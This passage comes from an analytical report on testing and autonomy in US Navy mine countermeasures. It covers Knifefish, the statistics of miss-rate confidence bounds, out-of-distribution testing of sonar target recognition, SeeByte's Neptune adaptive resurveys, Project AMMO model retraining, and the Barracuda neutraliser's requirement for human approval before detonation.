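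In May 2023 the Navy said it would pause Knifefish purchases while it pursued improvements, according to Navy Times' *US Navy declares its mine countermeasures suite ready for operations* (2023). An early Knifefish had taken part in the operational tests of the ship package, but only to show that sailors could launch, recover and operate it alongside the other systems. DOT&E had earlier listed the Block I vehicle as something to add after those tests. In fiscal 2024 the Navy removed it from the package's baseline, according to DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*, and the DOT&E list for fiscal 2025 does not include it.

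DOT&E gives no reason for the removal, so it would be wrong to treat it as a judgment on the classifier. Knifefish was still in use from littoral combat ships in May 2026, according to *SOF Week 2026* (Camargos Pereira, 2026). If the Navy has since tested Knifefish in the unfamiliar environments DOT&E asked for, it has not published the results.

The Navy is buying a different search vehicle, Lionfish, in much larger numbers. In November 2026, UA.News' *US Navy orders 82 underwater drones for mine detection* relayed a report of an order for 82 Lionfish, on top of 50 already in service. Lionfish replaces an older small vehicle, not Knifefish, and its sonar and software need separate evidence.

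### How many trials a low miss rate requires

Suppose a system misses each mine with probability p, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of no misses in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually want the largest miss rate that a clean result leaves plausible, and at 95 per cent confidence that is the value of p for which a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

largest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

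With 30 trials and no misses, the one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5 per cent. A system that misses 9.5 per cent of mines would still have a 5 per cent chance of completing the test without a miss, and one that misses 5 per cent would have about a 21 per cent chance.

| Trials with no misses | Largest plausible miss rate at 95% confidence |
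|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

Bringing the highest plausible miss rate below 1 per cent takes 299 trials with no misses, or 473 with one. One miss in 30 trials leaves a miss rate of almost 15 per cent plausible.

Repeated passes over the same object are not independent trials. If a vehicle surveys a field of 25 surrogates six times and finds every surrogate each time, it records 150 successes. The limit would be 2 per cent if these were independent, but a surrogate that lies at an easy angle on clean sand will be easy to find on every pass. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of passes per object and ρ is the correlation between passes. With a correlation of 0.5, the 150 successes count as about 43 independent ones, and the limit rises to 6.7 per cent. If the passes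 are perfectly correlated, only the 25 objects count and the limit is 11.3 per cent.

Pooling mine types can hide a weakness in the same way. A trial with 290 unburied bottom mines, nine buried ones and no misses meets the overall requirement of 299 successes. For the buried mines alone, however, nine successes are still consistent with a miss rate as high as 28 per cent. Testers therefore need to report results for each mine type and burial depth separately. Four mine types at three depths on two seabeds make 24 combinations. Showing a miss rate below 5 per cent in each would take 1,416 trials in total without a miss, and below 1 per cent would take 7,176.

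No navy is likely to run thousands of independent trials at sea. Analysts can reduce the number needed by assuming that performance changes smoothly with depth, so that results at 20 and 40 centimetres help predict performance at 30. They can also run simulations, which are cheap but need sea trials to show that the simulated sonar behaves like the real one. A navy with only 30 trials, all successful, can still use the software in a role that suits the evidence, such as ranking contacts for an analyst who will also look at the rest of the images, but 30 trials are not enough to let it declare a channel clear unaided.

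### Withholding mines and seabeds from development

More trials against familiar mines reduce the effect of luck, but they do not show how the system would perform against new ones. To test that, an independent body has to set aside some mine variants and some areas before training begins. The developers then freeze the software, including its sensitivity setting, and operators run it in the withheld areas, where the withheld variants lie among real clutter that divers or cameras have already identified. Once the developers have studied the results, those variants are no longer new, so the next version must be tested on different ones.

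For this purpose, the number of variants matters as much as the number of passes. If software reliably recognises all five withheld variants, it could still fail on up to 45 per cent of variants from the same population, according to the formula. That figure assumes future mines resemble a random draw from that population, but an enemy who knows roughly what the software can recognise will choose mines it can't.

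Researchers have begun to test target recognition software on data from locations left out of its training. In *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026) trained neural networks on sonar data from two locations and tested them on a third, repeating the process so that each location was the test site once. Synthetic aperture sonar combines echoes from successive positions of the vehicle into one sharp image. Earlier work mostly kept networks small, for fear that large ones would memorise the few training images available. Moore and colleagues compared six network designs in 14 sizes and found that larger versions were often much better and never worse. All of their large networks significantly outperformed two recently published baselines.

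This is much closer to entering new water than a random split of images from one survey. It still covers only three locations, and it does not systematically withhold types of target. Moore and colleagues also calculate one of their two scores at the decision threshold that gives the best result, whereas a crew in new water has to set the threshold before it knows which contacts are mines.

*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a paper on object detection in general, describes two ways a detector can fail on an unfamiliar object. It may label the object as something it was trained to recognise, or it may miss the object entirely. In mine clearance, mislabelling is usually the lesser problem, because a new type of mine labelled as an old one still goes on the contact list.

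Radar research offers a way to test whether software can flag objects of a type missing from its training. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026) withheld cargo ships, fishing vessels and tankers from training, one at a time, and compared four measures of the software's uncertainty. In a mine trial, testers could leave out one type of mine and count how often the software referred it to a person. A navy could then automate the confident classifications and have people review the doubtful ones. This would not help with objects the detector had missed.

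There is some evidence that sonar software can cope with objects unlike anything in its training. The model in *BenthicDINO* (2026) learned from images of seabed without any man-made structures. The test used a dataset of 28 shipwreck sites in Lake Huron and averaged scores over 13 test sites that contained wrecks. The model outlined the wrecks better than models trained on labelled wreck images. A network first trained on ordinary photographs did better still, with an overlap score of 0.445 (the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by their combined area). The result is encouraging for learned sonar features, but wrecks are much larger than mines, so it is little evidence of how well such software would find a small object half buried in mud.

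Research on mines often relies on small, familiar datasets. *Mine-JEPA* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used 1,170 public side-scan sonar images, 304 of which contained labelled objects (437 mine-like and 231 harmless). Its model learned general features from unlabelled patches of the images before learning to classify the labelled objects. On separating mines from everything else, it scored 0.935 on F1, which combines the share of mines found with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 1. DINOv3, a general image model trained on 1.7 billion images, scored 0.922. The *Mine-JEPA* model found about 91 per cent of the mine-like objects, compared with 88 per cent for DINOv3.

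That test set contained only 86 patches. If about half showed mine-like objects, the model missed roughly four, and a true miss rate of nearly 20 per cent remains plausible. The test data did not hold out a site or a mine type, and the unlabelled learning used all 1,170 images, including those used for testing. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try a broader range of mines, sonars or operating conditions. They also found that extra training on sonar images reduced DINOv3's score on a harder, three-way task from 0.810 to 0.706. An update meant to improve a classifier can make it worse, so a navy cannot assume that the old version's test results apply to the new one.

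Larger datasets should allow stricter tests. *Sonar Image Datasets* (2025) surveys the public collections, and *SCTD 3.0* (2026) adds a large one from real marine surveys. It is less clear whether navies will demand such tests. Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a 2023 call for research by small companies, sought software that could learn from new data. When a bidder asked whether the sensors would change, the Navy said they probably would, but that it had "no expectation for the algorithm to perform against datasets it was not trained on". That condition is fair for a research contract, but it excludes testing the software on unfamiliar data, which it would face with new mines.

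### Extending autonomy to other threats

The Knifefish evidence extends most readily to buried mines, since the 2019 test included some. To test detection at different depths, testers would bury surrogate mines at measured depths in sand and in mud, and measure the depths again before each run because waves and currents move sediment. The results would give a detection rate for each depth. A commander does not know how deep the enemy's mines have sunk, but can find out the type of seabed. A navy might therefore let software clear hard ground, where mines cannot sink far, well before letting it clear deep mud.

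Success against moored and bottom surrogates provides almost no evidence about performance against drifting mines, which can enter a lane after the search and may float near the surface, where waves disturb sonar. Testers would have to measure how often the system finds a moving object before it reaches a ship, in different sea states and currents. They would count each release of a drifting surrogate as one trial and report how long the lane stays safe after a search. Automatic firing is more tempting against a drifting mine than against one on the seabed because there is less time to respond, but it is also more dangerous because the clutter at the surface includes fishing gear and small boats with people in them.

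Rocket-propelled mines sit in deep water and launch a charge upwards at a passing ship. Knifefish was designed for shallow water, so a good classification record there would be irrelevant if the vehicle could not search at the mine's depth. Because these mines can strike at a distance, the cleared lane must also be wider, which means more seabed to search. Rocket-delivered mines are a different threat. Altman, Trevithick and Rogoway (2026), in *Iranian Launchers Struck By U.S. Held Exotic And Highly Concerning Rocket-Delivered Sea Mines*, reported that US forces had hit launchers loaded with them. Such a mine may work like any other once in the water, but its casing has to fit a rocket and survive the landing, so its shape may be new to the software. An enemy can also use rockets to mine a lane again after a force has cleared it. Evidence for autonomy would have to cover both how well the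 software recognises the new shape and how quickly a lane can be searched again.

Improvised mines are the hardest case for software that learns from examples, because there is no catalogue from which testers could withhold variants. A builder can use an oil drum or a gas cylinder, the kind of rubbish that developers teach a classifier to ignore to reduce false alarms. Devices that a separate team builds and the developers have never seen would make a better test than another set of standard surrogates. Even so, a good result would be weak evidence that the software could recognise the next builder's design. A more defensible use of automation is to flag every object that does not appear in a peacetime survey, so that a person can examine camera pictures of it.

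Old munitions, such as shells and bombs left from past wars, may be smaller than a typical naval mine, and decades in the sea have corroded or buried many of them. *A fully convolutional neural network to classify UXOs* (2026) uses electromagnetic induction rather than sonar to classify unexploded ordnance. An instrument applies a changing magnetic field and measures the response of the metal. Success with sonar does not show that such a system works, and its trials would need to include local scrap metal as clutter as well as the local types of munition. Clearing old munitions is usually less urgent than clearing mines in wartime, so the delay from requiring a person to approve each charge probably matters little.

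## Adapting recognition software to new seabeds: Neptune and Project AMMO

A navy using recognition software in unfamiliar water can make up for the software's weaknesses by changing either the survey or the software itself. Neptune, made by the Edinburgh company SeeByte, changes the survey and can send a vehicle back over ground where recognition has probably gone badly. The US Navy's Project AMMO retrains the recognition software and can put a new version on a vehicle within days. With either approach, the vehicle may follow a plan or run a program different from the one a person approved.

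### From sonar image to contact list

A side-scan sonar sends pulses of sound to either side of the vehicle and records the echoes. Each pulse adds one line to the image as the vehicle moves forward. An object on the seabed appears as a bright patch, because its near side reflects sound well, with a dark shadow behind it where no sound reaches the bottom. On flat ground, the length of the shadow gives the object's height:

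object height = vehicle height × shadow length ÷ (distance to object + shadow length)

If the vehicle is 10 metres above the seabed and an object 45 metres to the side casts a shadow 5 metres long, the object is 1 metre high.

Automatic target recognition searches the image for highlights and shadows like those of a mine. Kwon and colleagues recount that early programs measured features engineers had chosen, such as the geometry of the highlight and shadow. Neural networks now learn the features from labelled examples. A typical program divides the image into small overlapping patches and scores each on how closely it resembles the mines in the training data. It then merges neighbouring high scores into a single contact with a position, discards contacts that score below a threshold, and puts the rest in the contact list.

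The chance that a contact is a mine depends on the amount of clutter in the area as well as on the software's score, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 per cent chance. Suppose an area contains 20 mines and 2,000 clutter objects, and the software at its current threshold detects 90 per cent of the mines and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the clutter. It misses two mines and raises 118 alerts, of which 100 are clutter and only 18, or 15 per cent, are mines.

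Moving the threshold to reduce missed mines increases false alarms, and vice versa. The table adds two invented settings to the example and assumes that a vehicle needs half an hour to inspect each alert.

| Threshold | Mines detected | False alarms | Alerts | Share that are mines | Inspection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (70% detection, 1% false alarms) | 14 | 20 | 34 | 41% | 17 hours |
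| Middle (90%, 5%) | 18 | 100 | 118 | 15% | 59 hours |
| Sensitive (95%, 15%) | 19 | 300 | 319 | 6% | 160 hours |

The middle setting finds four more mines than the strict one and takes 42 more hours of inspection. The sensitive setting finds one more mine than the middle one and takes about 100 more hours. A commander might accept that much extra time to find one more mine in a lane that tankers will use, but not in water that ships can avoid.

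A rough seabed worsens the trade-off between detection and false alarms. If the middle threshold gave 70 per cent detection and 20 per cent false alarms there, the software would find 14 mines among 414 alerts. On the easier seabed, the strict threshold finds 14 mines among only 34 alerts. No threshold can match that performance on the rough seabed, because mines and rocks receive similar scores there.

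### Why recognition fails on difficult seabeds

*Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing* (Guerneve, Loizou and colleagues, 2024) reports that SeeByte's engineers have seen recognition degrade rapidly in operational use once a vehicle leaves benign seabed. Strongly textured seabed causes false detections and hides real objects. Rocks and sand ripples, as *BenthicDINO* notes, produce bright echoes followed by hard shadows, and so does a mine.

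The object itself can also look different. Marine growth covers it, currents scour the sand around it, and ridges in the seabed block the sonar's view. Navigation errors alter its apparent size. In the height formula, a 10 per cent error in the vehicle's height above the seabed produces a 10 per cent error in the object's calculated height.

Much of the available training data leaves these conditions out. The early naval collections that *SCTD 3.0* reviews were recorded at a fixed sonar frequency on test ranges with flat, sandy bottoms and a few types of mine. Models trained on such data perform very well on similar data, but their performance drops steeply in another region, at another frequency or from another angle. Sonars operating at 240 and 450 kilohertz can produce quite different images of the same object, so a navy that fits a new sonar may need to retest its software even in home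 waters.

More labelled images would help, but seabeds are hard to label. An analyst can draw a box around a mine, but sand grades into gravel without a clear boundary, so two analysts may reasonably divide the same image differently. Guerneve and colleagues wanted measures of terrain that needed little or no labelling and that a vehicle could compute on board without a link to its operator.

### Two measures of terrain

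One of their methods tests the recognition software during the mission by adding simulated targets to sonar images. A program estimates the shape of the seabed from a sonar image, inserts a three-dimensional computer model of a target at a random place, and calculates how the sonar would have imaged it. A generative adversarial network, a neural network trained to produce images that another network cannot distinguish from real ones, then makes the result look more like the vehicle's own sonar data. Finally, the recognition software searches the altered image.

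Because the program places the targets itself, it can count hits and misses without human labels. It repeats this with targets in other places and averages the results into a map of the chance of detection at each point. This takes between half a second and a minute for an image made from 1,000 sonar pulses, depending on the accuracy wanted, so it can run during a survey.

In the published example, the map showed low detection rates over marine growth and at long range, where shadows cover more of the image. It agreed well with a separate map of seabed types, but this is weaker evidence than a comparison with real objects laid on the same ground, which the 2024 paper does not include. Simulated sonar images often fail to reproduce growth on a target or changes in the speed of sound, according to *SCTD 3.0*. If the software finds simulated targets more easily than real ones, the map will be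 too optimistic. The map also covers only modelled shapes, so a good score is weak evidence that the software would detect an unfamiliar mine type.

The other method sorts the seabed into types. A neural network summarises the texture of snippets three metres by three, and a clustering program groups similar snippets together. An operator then looks at the most typical snippets in each group and names it, for example "sand ripples" or "marine growth", merging groups where the difference does not matter. The operator does this once, before the mission, and the vehicle applies the names by itself. If two passes give the same spot different labels, the operator can have the program keep the most frequent label or, more cautiously, the most difficult one.

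Guerneve and colleagues tested the sorting on six simulated missions, each over a different seabed. It assigned snippets to the right mission with a precision of 85 per cent. This figure measures how well the program tells one seabed from another, not how well it detects mines. Most errors came from sonar artefacts, such as the blank strip under the vehicle where sound has yet to reach the bottom. Outside sonar experts also compared the labels with real images and confirmed that the labels matched, though the paper gives no figure for this.

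### A survey plan that changes during the mission

SeeByte built the imaginary-target method into Neptune. The operator sets a minimum acceptable chance of detection before the mission. Neptune marks the places where the chance is below this minimum, divides them into grid cells, and has the vehicle survey them again at the end of its planned route. The demonstration was a simulated mission, and Guerneve and colleagues do not report how many additional mines the repeat surveys found.

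A hypothetical survey shows the appeal of revisiting the cells where detection is less likely. Of 100 cells, 80 have a 90 per cent chance of detection and 20 have a 50 per cent chance, which averages 82 per cent. If a second look is independent of the first, revisiting the 20 hard cells raises the average to 87 per cent, while revisiting 20 easy cells raises it to only about 84 per cent.

The gain depends on the second look showing something new. An object hidden by terrain from one direction may be visible from another, and Guerneve and colleagues found that their difficulty map changed with the vehicle's heading. They concluded that a complete map needs two passes at right angles, which would roughly double the survey. A depth map from a downward-looking sonar might let the vehicle predict the effect of heading from a single pass, but they had not yet tried this.

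Automating Neptune's revisits is fairly safe because they only add searching. If the map wrongly marks a cell as difficult, the vehicle wastes some battery. But if a navy used the same map to skip second passes on ground that looked easy, a wrong entry could leave a mine undetected. Skipping passes should therefore require separate approval from adding them.

Johnson, Patrón and Lane were already concerned with understanding such decisions in *The importance of trust between operator and AUV* (2007). They argued that operators may lose trust in a vehicle that can change its own plan and behave in ways they cannot predict. They proposed presenting the plan in ordinary language and in graphics that borrowed from computer games, so that users could check it before the vehicle ran it.

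With Neptune, a check before launch covers only part of what the vehicle will do, because the final route depends on what the sonar finds. The operator can still approve the rule that produces the route, along with limits on area and time. The terrain labels help because a sailor can learn more from "revisiting marine growth" than from "detection estimate 0.4". A short message like that might also get through while the vehicle is submerged. In *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications*, Robb, Scharff Willners and colleagues (2018), again with Patrón, worked on ordinary-language exchanges over underwater links that carry little data and often drop out.

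Explaining the plan becomes harder when several programs share control, because an operator who wants to know why a vehicle turned back must first find out which program turned it. Shephard Media's *Simulated MCM survey includes multi-architecture autonomy* describes a study, funded by the US Office of Naval Research, in which Neptune and software from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology jointly controlled one vehicle in a simulated mine survey. The next phase was to explore more complex ways of delegating work between them.

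### Project AMMO

Neptune works around a weak classifier without changing it, while Project AMMO tries to replace the classifier before its weakness matters. The US Navy started the project in 2022 with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces. According to Verdict (2024), the partners were concerned that machine learning models were inaccurate and adapted slowly to new environments and enemy attacks. An update could take six months, partly because sailors had to take a vehicle out of the sea to install it.

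The project produced a pipeline, a connected set of tools for training, tracking and replacing models. Developers train a new model on sonar and camera data collected by the vehicles. The Navy can then send the model remotely to a vehicle that has surfaced. Other tools monitor how models perform in the field, so developers can find failures and send out corrections. Edwards, in *DIU, Navy Issue Success Memos to 5 Machine Learning Operations Toolset Providers*, names the five companies that built the tools: Arize AI, Domino Data Lab, Fiddler AI, Latent AI and Weights & Biases. The recognition models come from other developers, including Northrop Grumman, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and SeeByte.

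The Navy tried the whole cycle in autumn 2023 at an exercise called an Integrated Battle Problem. Commander Eli Ford, a Navy programme manager quoted by Edwards, said participants collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and returned the updated models to operators. The Defense Innovation Unit said the pipeline cut update time by 97 per cent. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the time fell from six months to a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 3 per cent of six months is between five and six days.

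Bloomberg reported in 2024 that vehicles with the software were already in the Indo-Pacific region. Alex Campbell, who led the Defense Innovation Unit's work with the Navy, said the technology had helped halve the time needed to search the seabed for mines. Missions used ten fewer sailors and were two days shorter. Sailors still reviewed images from the vehicles before clearing an area.

The Navy has since spent much more. Domino Data Lab received $16.5 million in 2025, when the project was already expanding beyond mine countermeasures, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). The Department of War's *Contracts for April 22, 2026* (2026) lists a further contract, worth $16.6 million for the first year and about $99.7 million if the Navy takes up every option to April 2031.

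In a Reuters report, *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options*, Stone (2026) linked this contract to the search for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz. The official notice describes software for systems throughout the department and does not mention mines. Domino's chief operating officer told Stone that vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in a week instead of a year, but he was describing a hypothetical redeployment. A Navy spokesman had no immediate comment. The contract shows that the Navy wants faster retraining, but not that a retrained model has found mines in the strait.

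### Figures for speed and figures for accuracy

The published results of Project AMMO measure speed or staffing. The 97 per cent cut is in update time, and Campbell's figures cover mission length and the number of sailors. None is a detection or false alarm rate, although inaccuracy was one of the original worries. The manufacturer's figures also measure speed. Domino's *Mean time to effect* (2026) claims that retraining fell from 12 months to 6 days and deployment from 6 months to 6 days. Official accounts describe a single update process that once took six months, so the starting point for the speed claims is unclear.

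A search can get faster without recognition improving. In the invented minefield, a navy could cut inspection from 59 hours to 17 by choosing the strict threshold, but it would miss six mines instead of two. Nothing suggests that the Navy did this, but the halved search time alone doesn't rule it out. Sailors reviewing the images would catch the extra misses only if they saw more than those the software had selected.

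Monitoring in the field has the same blind spot. After vehicles inspect the 118 alerts in the example, developers know that 100 were clutter, but they learn nothing about the two mines that raised no alert. Retraining on that feedback gives the model many examples of clutter but none of the mines it missed, so it may flag fewer objects and miss more mines. To correct for this, testers have to lay surrogate mines among the real clutter or send cameras to randomly chosen spots where the software found nothing.

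The same Pentagon office did publish accuracy targets for a competition it ran with the Navy in 2026. For detecting bottom mines, the Defense Innovation Unit's *MCM Modernization Prize Challenge* (2026) set a preferred standard of at least a 60 per cent probability of classification and at most a 40 per cent probability of false alarm. In the invented minefield, 60 per cent would mean finding 12 of the 20 mines. The notice does not define the false alarm figure, which would mean 800 false alarms if it is a share of clutter objects, but eight if it is a share of alerts. For attacking bottom mines, a system had to reject 95 per cent of clutter, and an operator had to authorise the attack.

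These targets applied to mines that were exposed or lightly covered with silt. *Navy selects 3 companies to develop mine countermeasure technology* (Ceder, 2026) reported that 11 of 80 applicants took part and that BeeX, BlackSea Technologies and Vatn Systems won prizes. The Navy said the winners had shown they could locate, identify and destroy mines, and a programme manager praised the progress from open call to contracting options in under four months. The report gives no detection or false alarm scores.

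### Whether an updated classifier keeps its autonomy

If a navy has tested a classifier well enough to let it discard low-scoring contacts without human review, and developers then retrain it for a rocky seabed, the test results apply only to the old version. Retraining can make a model worse, as it did with DINOv3. The old threshold for discarding contacts may also no longer suit the new version, because a score of 0.7 may not mean the same thing in both versions.

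An average can hide a drop in performance, as it can when a single trial pools mine types. In this hypothetical comparison, testers run both versions of the software on stored sonar images of 300 surrogate mines.

| Surrogate mines | Found by old version | Found by new version |
|---|---|---|
| 40 half-buried | 30 (75%) | 21 (53%) |
| 260 others | 240 (92%) | 255 (98%) |
| All 300 | 270 (90%) | 276 (92%) |

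The new version scores better overall, but a commander operating over soft mud should keep the old one. The comparison is fair only if both versions search the same images.

Repeating a full sea trial for each update is impractical. A navy that updated its software every six days would produce about 60 versions a year. Showing that each version has a miss rate below 5 per cent would take 59 trials without a miss, or more than 3,500 trials a year in total. But refusing updates until the next major trial is no safer. The old version has no test results from the rocky seabed either, and developers may already know that it performs badly there.

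The solution is to decide separately which version to install and how much autonomy to give it. To justify installing an update, developers need evidence that it performs better than the old version in the water where the vehicle is about to work. To let it discard contacts without human review, they need evidence that its miss rate is low enough. An update could easily meet the lower standard and fail the higher one, in which case it would be installed, but people would go back to reviewing the full sonar record.

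Stored images can supply much of the evidence within a six-day cycle, provided that developers never train on them and testers replace them as repeated use makes them less useful as a test. SeeByte's simulated targets could add a quick comparison on the new seabed, with both versions of the software searching for the same objects. Tests with a few real surrogates would then show whether the simulation was misleading. The US safety guide's rule that newly learned behaviour needs validation before use supports this testing, though the programme decides how much to do.

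Human review during the first missions can limit the harm from a bad update. Seapower Magazine's *Bedrock Ocean Exploration Launches Onboard Automated Target Recognition with Real-Time Human Review* (2026), a company press release, announces recognition software that runs on board commercial survey vehicles while people check its results. For a new classifier in mined water, the reviewers should also see a sample of the images it rejected and every contact on which the old and new versions disagree. They would still not see a mine that both versions missed unless it was in the sample.

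Retraining can also improve decisions that a navy has already made. If a vehicle keeps its complete sonar record, analysts can run the retrained software on lanes already searched and may find mines that the earlier version missed, without another survey. The navy has to record which version searched each lane. If the vehicle keeps only pictures of its alerts to save storage space, analysts can't recheck the rest of the lane.

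Campbell told Bloomberg in 2024 that the Navy would also explore using the AMMO technology to identify enemy ships and aircraft. Developers can reuse the pipeline for that, including its tools for tracking and distributing models, but the miss rates measured in mine trials don't apply to these new targets.

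## Barracuda: a neutraliser that waits for a person's approval

Barracuda is an underwater vehicle that the American company Raytheon is developing for the US Navy. It carries an explosive charge to a suspected mine and blows up with it. People can correct a search vehicle's mistakes for as long as they keep its recordings, but they have to catch Barracuda's mistakes before it explodes. Barracuda finds the object by itself, and an operator then looks at a picture and decides whether to fire.

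### One engagement, from sonar cue to detonation

An unmanned boat from a littoral combat ship tows an AQS-20C sonar, which searches the seabed, the surrounding water and the water ahead. Recognition software picks out mine-like objects. Osborn, in *U.S. Navy continues to fast-track a “take the man out...”*, quotes Captain Danielle George, then the Navy's programme manager for mine warfare, on this step in a 2019 demonstration. She said the software sent the operator a snapshot and a prompt asking whether to blow the object up.

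*Raytheon Demonstrates Unmanned Single-Sortie Mine Sweeping for Navy* (Burgess, 2019) gives the clearest account of the planned sequence. The boat launches a Barracuda on the same pass, from a sonobuoy-sized tube (sonobuoys are listening devices that aircraft drop into the sea). Neither Burgess nor Osborn specifies whether a person or the boat's software orders the launch. If an operator selects the contact at launch, the weapon already counts as semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09, and the later approval is an additional safeguard. If the software orders the launch, the later approval is the only time a person selects the target.

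Once in the water, the vehicle releases a float that communicates with the boat by radio and with the vehicle by sound, since radio waves hardly penetrate seawater. The ship sends the mission plan through the boat. The vehicle then follows a search track until its own sonar finds the object, and its software selects the echo that matches the contact from the towed sonar. If several similar objects are nearby, the vehicle could go to the wrong one with no sign of an error.

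The vehicle stops two to three feet (60 to 90 centimetres) from the object and hovers. Andy Wilde, a Raytheon director, told Burgess that it can hold its position even when the current shifts a moored mine on its cable. Hovering makes it practical to seek approval after the vehicle has reached the object, because a vehicle that had to keep moving would give the operator only a passing view. The vehicle sends a picture to the ship, where the operator confirms that the object is a mine and commands the detonation. Software handles detection, classification and the approach, while a person identifies the object and decides whether to fire.

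The August 2019 demonstration used a surplus river craft in place of the unmanned boat and a prototype called Nemo in place of Barracuda. Nemo found a mine-like object moored in Narragansett Bay, Rhode Island, sent pictures and, on command, touched the object to simulate firing. The demonstration showed that the steps could be completed in sequence in one outing, but a test on one object gives no useful estimate of how often they would fail.

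A real attack destroys the camera along with the vehicle, and the boat continues along its track. A commander who wants to know whether the mine has been neutralised has to send something else to check.

### What the operator loses without a cable

The US Navy already has two neutralisers, SeaFox and Archerfish, that an operator steers through a fibre-optic cable. *U.S. Navy Mine Warfare Programs* (George, 2020) lists SeaFox among the systems on crewed minehunters and Archerfish among those for helicopters. The cable unwinds behind the vehicle and carries live video to the operator and steering commands back. An operator who is unsure about an object can steer the vehicle around it, look for a mooring cable or a firing horn, and back away.

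The cable also limits the mission because it can snag on a wreck or the mine's own mooring, and the boat or helicopter has to stay within its length until the neutraliser fires. Steering occupies one operator for the whole approach. Without a cable, the boat can move on and one person can oversee several vehicles. RTX, Raytheon's parent company, claims this as an increase in "operator bandwidth" on its undated product page, *Barracuda Mine Neutralization System*.

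The operator gets much less information in return, because sound carries far less data than glass fibre. Suppose the acoustic link carries 5 kilobits per second and the vehicle sends a compressed picture of 50 kilobytes, or 400 kilobits:

transfer time = picture size ÷ link speed = 400 ÷ 5 = 80 seconds

Live video at one megabit per second would need 200 times that link's capacity. An operator who wanted to see the other side of the object would have to wait for the vehicle to move, then wait another 80 seconds for the picture. These figures are illustrative because neither Raytheon nor the Navy has published the link's speed.

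Trade reports also disagree about the link between the vehicle and its buoy, which is more likely to be acoustic than wired. RTX and Burgess both describe an acoustic link, and RTX calls the vehicle untethered. Seapower's *Sea-Air-Space*, a report from the 2025 trade show of that name, describes the vehicle as tethered to the buoy. A wire could carry pictures quickly, leaving the radio as the main constraint.

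Even with a fast link, the software would choose where to stop and what to photograph. A Barracuda operator starts with a view chosen by the software that brought the vehicle there and may not know what lies outside the frame, whereas a SeaFox operator can look for evidence that the object is harmless.

Barracuda has not made cables obsolete. HigherGov's *Airborne Mine Neutralization Systems*, a summary of Navy budget plans, says the Navy is buying more Archerfish as it retires SeaFox and older ships and helicopters. VideoRay's *Breaching the Barriers* (2026), a sponsored article, describes equipment that lets operators beyond the horizon launch, control and recover a tethered vehicle from an unmanned boat. The cable runs only as far as the boat. Since a tethered system can therefore also keep sailors out of the minefield, the main advantage of removing the cable is that the boat can leave.

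### Tests so far and the route to production

Raytheon tested a production-representative vehicle at a US Navy laboratory in 2024. Daigle (2024), in *Semi-autonomous mine-neutralizing system gets trial at U.S. Navy facility*, reports that the company said the vehicle had detected, tracked and held position on a target on its own.

Accounts of the next tests conflict. In spring 2025, Seapower reported that the vehicle had so far been tethered to its controlling craft in two months of trials in Narragansett Bay. From the same trade show, Shephard's *Raytheon’s Barracuda completes anti-mine tests as company looks to expand role* (2025) reported that the completed tests had included untethered operation. That July, Raytheon announced what it called the first untethered, semi-autonomous demonstration in open water (Taylor, 2025, *Barracuda underwater drone conducts untethered open-water test*).

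Naval Today's *RTX's Raytheon tests its Barracuda mine neutralizer in open waters* reports Raytheon's claim that Barracuda navigated, communicated, and detected and identified targets independently in this demonstration. The reports do not state how many runs or targets there were, or whether the vehicle ever stopped beside the wrong object. A navy considering whether to drop the approval would need to know how often an operator had to reject the vehicle's choice.

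The plan in 2025 was for Raytheon to continue its trials against bottom, moored and near-surface mine shapes into 2026. The Navy would start development testing in 2026, and operational testing and initial production in 2027. That schedule appears to have slipped. HigherGov's *Barracuda Mine Neutralization* includes a Navy forecast of a production contract around the first quarter of 2028, worth between $100 million and $250 million. The July 2025 reports gave a looser target of initial production and initial operational capability by 2030. The Navy does not appear to have announced the start of its own tests.

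In 2020 the Navy's stated mission for the first version was near-surface mines only, although RTX says Barracuda can also attack mines on the seabed and in the water column. HigherGov's *Surface & Shallow Water Mine Countermeasures*, another budget summary, lists deeper mines and mines on the seabed as possible later additions. Near-surface targets will test the vehicle's ability to hold still among waves, but success against them would be weak evidence that an operator could recognise a bottom mine half covered in sand.

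Each test vehicle can fire only once, so the number of vehicles limits what the Navy can learn. Seapower's *Raytheon’s Barracuda Sea Mine Assassin Progresses in Development* gives 65 vehicles for the Navy's trials, while its trade-show report gives 85. If the Navy fired all 85 at mines and every shot worked, it still could not rule out a failure rate of up to 3.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If it divided them about equally among bottom, moored and near-surface mines, the limit for each group would be about 10 per cent. An approach that ends without firing costs much less, because the Navy can recover the vehicle and use it again. The Navy should therefore be able to collect far more evidence on whether Barracuda finds the right object than on whether it destroys it.

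### Why approval is required "for now"

Seapower's two Barracuda reports say that the operator confirms the mine "for now". Osborn reports that, in January 2020, George and Wilde explained that the technology could already operate with complete autonomy but that doctrine required a person to decide whether to explode a mine. George said of Barracuda: "It can be used autonomously, but that is not what we plan to do."

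Both the Navy's programme manager and the manufacturer made the claim, but it is weaker than it sounds. In 2020, Barracuda had not passed its critical design review, and its first announced untethered run in open water was more than five years away. Engineers can make a vehicle fire without approval by removing one condition from its software, but they need a test record to show that it would fire at the right objects, and Barracuda did not have one.

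"Doctrine" here means the Navy's own practice, which is stricter than the Pentagon's directive. The Navy could therefore end the practice, with little change to the vehicle, once it had passed the senior review. Operators could then be supervising the same hardware under a much looser rule.

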